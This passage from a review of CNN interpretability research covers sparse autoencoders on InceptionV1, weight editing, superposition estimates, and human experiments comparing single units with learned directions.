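From mixed3a onwards, InceptionV1 has parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton trained her main SAEs on single branches because she expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. She later trained one on the whole of mixed3b. Some of its features, which tended to be curve detectors, had about 80% of their weight on units of the 5 × 5 branch, but many others seemed to be spread across branches. The single-branch SAEs must therefore have missed some of what the layer represents.

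*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. Ordinary SAEs often have many dead directions, which rarely or never become active. Bozoukov therefore used a version without the penalty, which keeps the 32 largest values of z for each pattern and sets the rest to zero.

In mixed4a, the directions concentrated on the 5 × 5 branch seem to detect complex shapes. In mixed4b they respond to animals in particular poses or positions, and by mixed4d and mixed4e to particular species. Colour directions in mixed4d rely more on a 1 × 1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a circuit in which directions for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed a direction for animal faces in mixed4c. That direction feeds others for white fur and dog legs in mixed4d.

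Some of this evidence for specialisation is weak. Bozoukov counts the mixed4c direction as specialised because about 40% of its norm (the length of its weight vector) lies on the 5 × 5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 units. But if he used the ordinary Euclidean norm, a direction spread evenly over the whole layer would have √(64/512), or about 35%, of its norm on that branch. Like Gorton, he gives examples but no full count.

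### Rewiring and editing a network

A stronger test is to use the directions to change the network and see whether it behaves as predicted. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), Hesse and colleagues rewire a CNN to split a channel that responds to several concepts into separate channels, one for each concept. The method relies on the concepts having different activation patterns in the previous layer.

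In a simple case, a channel might respond to cats through its weights from units for whiskers and fur, and to cars through its weights from units for wheels and metal. The channel could be split into two copies, one with the cat weights and the other with the car weights. If both copies keep the original channel's outgoing weights, the next layer receives nearly the same total input as before whenever only one of the two objects is present.

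The method works only for channels whose concepts are already separate in the layer below. When it succeeds, it shows that the concepts were mixed at that channel, as happened with InceptionV1's car feature. It doesn't show why training mixed them, because an accident of initialisation and a shortage of units would leave the same pattern of weights.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, tested SAE directions by editing the weights of a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs into ten categories. He trained the SAE on the last layer before the output and changed each output weight w according to

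w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is the unit's share in the chosen direction and α the strength of the edit. Suppressing the direction most active for churches reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other categories. Suppressing one that responds to towers lowered accuracy for petrol pumps, some of which are column-shaped, but hardly affected churches. Flovik suggests that the network has other evidence for a church, such as stained glass.

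So the network's classifications depend on the units that make up these directions. But the layer sits directly below the output, where the network must have a separate set of weights for each of only ten categories, so a direction for churches is much less surprising there than in the middle of InceptionV1. In a similar test with 100 categories, more categories shared directions and the edits had larger side effects.

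### Measuring superposition

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use SAEs to estimate how many features a layer holds. They calculate pᵢ, the share of the SAE's total activity that goes to direction i, and then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

ψ = F / N

where N is the number of units. F is the effective number of features, and ψ above 1 indicates superposition. Suppose a layer has two units and the SAE uses four directions. If each accounts for a quarter of the activity, F is 4 and ψ is 2. If one accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, F drops to 2.6 and ψ to 1.3.

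In toy networks where the correct count was known, the estimates correlated with it at 0.94. Bereska and colleagues also varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of units in a small network trained on a logic task. As the dictionary grew, the count levelled off when λ was 0.1 or above but kept rising when λ was 0.01, because the SAE kept splitting single features into finer ones. They recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings rather than as a literal count.

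They applied it to a prediction about adversarial examples. In the pentagon, the reading for feature 1 is 1 when only that feature is active. Adding 0.2 to each of the two features furthest from it lowers the reading to 0.68. If each feature had its own dimension, the reading would stay at 1. Many overlapping features therefore give an attacker many small ways to change a reading. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attack in their toy networks more than tripled as superposition formed. If superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition.

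Bereska and colleagues trained small fully connected networks, small CNNs and ResNet-18s in this way. The number of effective features grew to as much as twice its original value with two categories, but fell by up to 60% with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold.

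The networks became more robust while their measured superposition increased, which counts against a simple link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. Interference may still contribute to adversarial examples in some networks. Robust training also changes the activations, so a difference in F could partly reflect how well the SAE fits them.

### What a sparse dictionary can establish

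An SAE returns sparse directions because its training rewards them, whether or not the CNN uses those directions. A direction for edges or curves in a CNN's activations may also partly reflect structure already present in the images. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to patches of natural images and obtained filters that respond to edges, without training a classifier.

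SAEs also can't show whether the unit axes are special. If a researcher rotates all the activations before training the SAE, the same directions reappear, rotated, with the same loss. Non-negative matrix factorisation does depend on the axes, since a rotation can produce negative numbers, which the method doesn't allow.

Even if a layer does consist of overlapping features, an SAE may fail to recover them. Cui and colleagues analyse an idealised SAE without bias or sparsity penalty. They prove that it generally doesn't recover the true features completely unless these are extremely sparse, so that almost never more than one is active. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself and the other two have opposite directions:

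| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True values | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Values from the SAE | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

Feature 2 is actually the strongest but appears weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 disappears. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the reconstruction to dimensions that mix more features, and they report that this gives cleaner directions.

The lost values aren't entirely due to the SAE. The true values and the recovered ones produce the same activations, (0.5, 0.2), so no method could tell them apart from this layer alone, and neither can the network's later layers. If the network performs well, such combinations must be rare or must not matter to its task, and in either case the SAE's mistake is less serious than it looks.

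The results of Ivanitskiy and colleagues are also more encouraging, since they allow many features to be active at once in a large layer. But they cover only the problem of identifying which features are active when the directions are already known. Finding the directions is the harder problem for anyone studying a CNN.

One proposed control uses a statistical method called knockoffs. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, made a fake copy of each SAE feature, with the same correlations as the original but no link of its own to the labels. A feature passes if it predicts the labels clearly better than its copy does. Enkhbayar tested whether the 512 most active features in one layer of a small language model helped to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. With the expected share of false discoveries limited to 10%, 129 passed.

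A feature for place names would fail a test about film reviews but could still be real, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow. The method is useful for checking claims about a particular task, and researchers could try it on a CNN, but this study provides no evidence about how many of a CNN's SAE directions are genuine.

### Distributed over units, localist over directions

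If superposition describes CNNs correctly, whether their code is localist depends on the axes used to describe it. In the cat and car example, the code is distributed when the axes are the units, because each object activates both units. The same activations form a localist code if the axes are the cat and car directions.

The two descriptions agree exactly only when the features don't interfere. In the pentagon, the direction for feature 1 gives 0.31 when only its neighbour is active, so reading that direction alone can wrongly suggest that feature 1 is active. The ReLU and the bias remove such small errors, so the code is approximately localist as long as few features are active at once.

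The directions also don't have to represent the categories in the older debate. A direction for towers helps the network identify both churches and petrol pumps, and a church activates several directions. Such a layer would be localist for towers and stained glass but distributed for churches, much as the reading model's letter units are localist for letters and distributed for words.

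## Human judgements of single units and of directions

Advocates of dictionary learning often say that people find learned directions easier to understand than single units, a claim that only experiments with people can test. When Gale and colleagues showed participants images synthesised for a hidden unit of AlexNet, the participants could rarely name anything the images had in common. Most later experiments have asked participants to predict how strongly a unit will respond to a new image, which is easier than naming a common feature.

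### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it weakly. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant picks the one that activates the channel strongly, and a guess has a 50% chance of being correct.

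The examples were either ImageNet photographs or images synthesised by gradient ascent:

| What participants saw | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthesised images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine examples from each end (first experiment, 10 people) | 92% | 82% |
| Nine examples from each end (second experiment, 23 people) | 91% | 72% |
| One strongly activating example (second experiment) | 73% | 64% |

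Without any examples, accuracy was close to chance. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a baseline, but participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with them than with the visualisations. People familiar with CNNs did no better than lay people. Channels hand-picked for their clear visualisations were slightly easier than random ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

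These accuracies overstate how often participants knew the answer. If they know it in a share k of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. Participants with 92% accuracy then knew the answer in 84% of trials, and those with 72% accuracy knew it in 44%.

The researchers also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two new photographs from the extremes. This may favour photographs as examples, because the example photographs come from the same extremes as the correct answer. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units respond to natural images. They also say they were often surprised when participants found the right answer.

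### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Olah and colleagues had argued that synthesised images separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies it. If so, these images should help people predict how the unit's response changes when part of a photograph is hidden.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took photographs that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy that still activated the channel more strongly. Each kind of example had 50 crowd workers, and two of the researchers also did every version:

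| Examples | Crowd workers | Two researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthesised images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthesised images had no clear advantage over the other kinds of example. Every kind helped a little, but people were right 60% of the time without any information about the channel. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object would be right 63% of the time, so much of the performance above chance could come from people assuming that networks respond to prominent objects.

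The square has a fixed size and often covers more than the part that matters, which limits how precisely the task can test causes. Participants tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

A larger network has more units, so it might mix features less, and its units might be easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the standard task on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on ImageNet and others on 400 million images from the internet. More than 1,900 people took part.

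When the examples were photographs, people were about 80% accurate for every network. No network had clearer units than InceptionV1, and those in the ConvNeXt and one vision transformer were less clear. Networks that classified images more accurately, or made decisions more like people's, didn't have clearer units. Photographs were again better examples than synthesised images in seven of the networks. The researchers didn't synthesise images for the other two, which were vision transformers.

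The researchers then made the choice harder for two networks, a ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50, by taking the new photographs from less extreme parts of the unit's range. Accuracy with photographs as examples fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and accuracy with synthesised images fell almost to chance. The 99th percentile is still a very strong response, the 500th strongest among 50,000 photographs. Units that were easiest with extreme photographs didn't necessarily remain easy.

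These units may respond to something different at lower activations, which would make the harder task unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly. But a smooth distribution doesn't rule it out. A unit's strongest images can be unrepresentative, as with the CLIP unit that responds to East African symbols at high activations and to people's ethnicity at medium ones.

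Testing every unit in InceptionV1 this way would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares the new photographs with the examples by perceptual similarity. A unit's score is the average probability the program assigns to the right answer, and these scores correlate highly with human accuracy. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) also uses human accuracy on the standard task to validate an automatic index.

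The program's success suggests that the task mostly measures visual similarity among the images that activate a unit most strongly. A person can match two photographs of furry animals without knowing whether the unit responds to the fur, the ears or the background.

### Units against directions

All these experiments tested single units. In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues used the standard task to compare single units with directions. They started with 80 units from 43 layers of a ResNet-50, nearly the same units that the 2023 study tested.

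For each unit, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used CRAFT, the matrix factorisation method, to express the layer's activations as combinations of ten directions. They kept the direction that was strongest in the largest number of those photographs. Participants who judged directions saw photographs ranked by that direction, and the others saw photographs ranked by the original unit.

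The researchers recruited 560 people and analysed the 393 who passed their checks, each of whom completed 40 trials. These are the results of the three experiments:

| Experiment | People analysed | Units | Directions | Directions' lead in the deepest block of layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I: standard task | 138 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 8.2 points |
| II: examples matched by category | 133 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 17.1 points |
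| III: as in II, with some synthesised examples | 122 | 74.1% | 80.0% | 18.9 points |

The directions did significantly better in all three experiments, though the result was only narrowly significant in the first (p = 0.04). Their lead also grew with depth in each experiment. In the deepest block, accuracy for units fell from 80.2% in Experiment I to 68.3% in Experiment III, while the leads in the table imply that accuracy for directions fell only from about 88% to 87%.

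Experiment III replaced four of the nine photographs on each side with images made by MACO. Accuracy was significantly lower than in Experiment II, so adding synthesised images seems to have made the task harder.

### Recognising the category

Participants can sometimes find the right answer by recognising a category, without any idea of what the unit responds to. If all the weakly activating photographs show monkeys, and one of the two new photographs also shows a monkey, the other is probably correct.

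The researchers designed Experiment II to prevent this. For each set of strongly activating photographs, they searched the 400 most weakly activating ones for ten with the same mix of ImageNet categories. If there weren't enough, they used broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, going up as many as three levels.

With this control, the directions' lead grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points, although the difference between the two experiments wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). The lead should have shrunk if it came entirely from recognising categories, so the result counts against that explanation.

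But the control was probably least effective in the trials that needed it most. A unit that responds to fish scales will have few fish among the photographs that activate it least, so the search has to move to a broader category. If the trial then compares fish with other animals, participants can still solve it by ruling out the other animals. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that the control had only partly succeeded.

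### Coherence by construction

The method used to choose the directions may also have favoured them. CRAFT finds patterns of activation that recur across a unit's top photographs, and photographs with similar patterns tend to look alike. Ranking photographs by the most common pattern should therefore produce a more uniform set than ranking them by the unit, whether or not the network uses that pattern as a feature.

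One control would be to sort each unit's top photographs into groups by appearance and show participants the largest group. If accuracy rose as much as it did with CRAFT, the improvement would come from sorting the photographs and would be weak evidence about how the network represents them. Colin and colleagues didn't include this control.

They also tried choosing the direction, out of the ten, that was most often the strongest across 2,900 photographs instead of the unit's top 300. Accuracy was then 81%, which wasn't significantly better than for units (p = 0.164). They kept the first method after further analysis. The later experiments support the advantage of directions chosen by the first method, but the result depends on which method is used. The experiments also tested only one direction out of each ten, and the others may have been less coherent.

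A high score on this task also doesn't establish that a unit or direction stands for one thing, because participants can score well even when a unit responds to two unrelated things. Suppose two thirds of a unit's strongest photographs show cats and the rest show cars. If the correct answer is a car, the chance that none of the nine examples shows a car is (2/3)⁹, or about 3%, so participants will nearly always see a matching example.

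Colin and colleagues call visual coherence a loose proxy for interpretability and say that people may group images correctly without being able to explain what the images share. Their experiments provide good evidence that some directions select more coherent photographs than the units they came from, but weaker evidence that people understand those directions better.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares AlexNet's units with the principal components of their activations and reports that the units are less interpretable and give a less complete account of the network. The advantage of directions over units therefore doesn't seem to depend entirely on CRAFT.

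### Removing a direction

Colin and colleagues also tested whether the network relies more on directions than on single units. They took the 300 photographs that activated each unit or direction most, set that activation to zero, and measured how far the category score fell. Removing directions caused significantly larger falls than removing units, except in the first block of layers, and the difference grew with depth.

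However, removing a direction may be a much larger change than removing a single unit, because a direction can involve many units. Suppose ten units each output 1 and add one point to the score for "cat". Removing one unit lowers the score by one point, while removing a direction that covers all ten lowers it by ten. The direction looks ten times as important as a single unit, though it only combines the ten units' contributions.

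The selection method probably adds to this effect, because it favours directions that are strong in many photographs. A fairer test would compare a change along each direction with a random change of the same size in the same layer. The result shows that the network depends on the activity along these directions, but not that the directions divide up that activity better than the units do.

### How much people learn from the examples

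*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version of the 2024 preprint as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026). Its subtitle now contrasts "neuron-based" with "dictionary-based" representations instead of "local" with "distributed" ones. The new terms fit the experiments better because participants judged one direction at a time. The experiments therefore compared two sets of axes and didn't test whether the network's code was distributed.

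Some of the same researchers have since criticised the standard task. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal little or nothing about what the unit responds to. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could still see the weakly activating photographs and rule out the answer that resembled them. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants had already said that the weakly activating photographs in that study were important to their decisions.

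Differences in baseline affect comparisons between networks. The 2023 study reported 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline and conclude that the order reverses, since the ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 26. But the transformer's lower baseline also left room for a larger gain. As a share of the distance from the baseline to 100%, both gains are about 57% (23/40 and 26.4/46.4), so the two networks look equally clear.

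The baseline also matters when comparing units with directions. Participants scored 78.8% on the ResNet-50's units, which may be only about 19 points higher than they could score by elimination. The baseline for directions is unknown. If directions correspond more closely to object categories than units do, elimination may be easier with directions, which could explain part of their higher score.

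### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues (2026) propose two tasks. In both, participants see a synthesised image, nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, and heatmaps showing where the feature is active. They then either click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph or describe the feature in their own words. Neither task gives participants a set of answers to choose from, so they can't succeed by ruling out a wrong one.

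The researchers used these tasks to compare sparse-autoencoder directions in six vision transformers, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86 and DINOv2, which was trained without labels, scored 71. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but independent descriptions of those features agreed least, which suggests that confidence is a poor guide to understanding.

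Scores were higher for networks whose features were active in small, well-defined parts of the image. This correlation is suggestive at best because it comes from only six networks. The researchers used the clicking and describing tasks only for directions in transformers, so the results don't show whether directions in a CNN would keep their advantage over units in these tasks.

The six networks ranked similarly on clicking and describing, but other measures of clarity don't always agree. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also studied sparse autoencoders in vision transformers. A language model read captions of image patches and a direction's activation on each patch, then described what the direction responds to. A language model then used the description to predict the direction's activation on patches from other images. The score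 is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and the researchers checked the method in a user study.

This score didn't correlate with the usual measures of autoencoder quality, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, or with a measure based on how similar a direction's images are. The usual measures didn't correlate with one another either. If the same is true of CNNs, a direction whose images look alike may still be hard to describe well enough to predict its activations.
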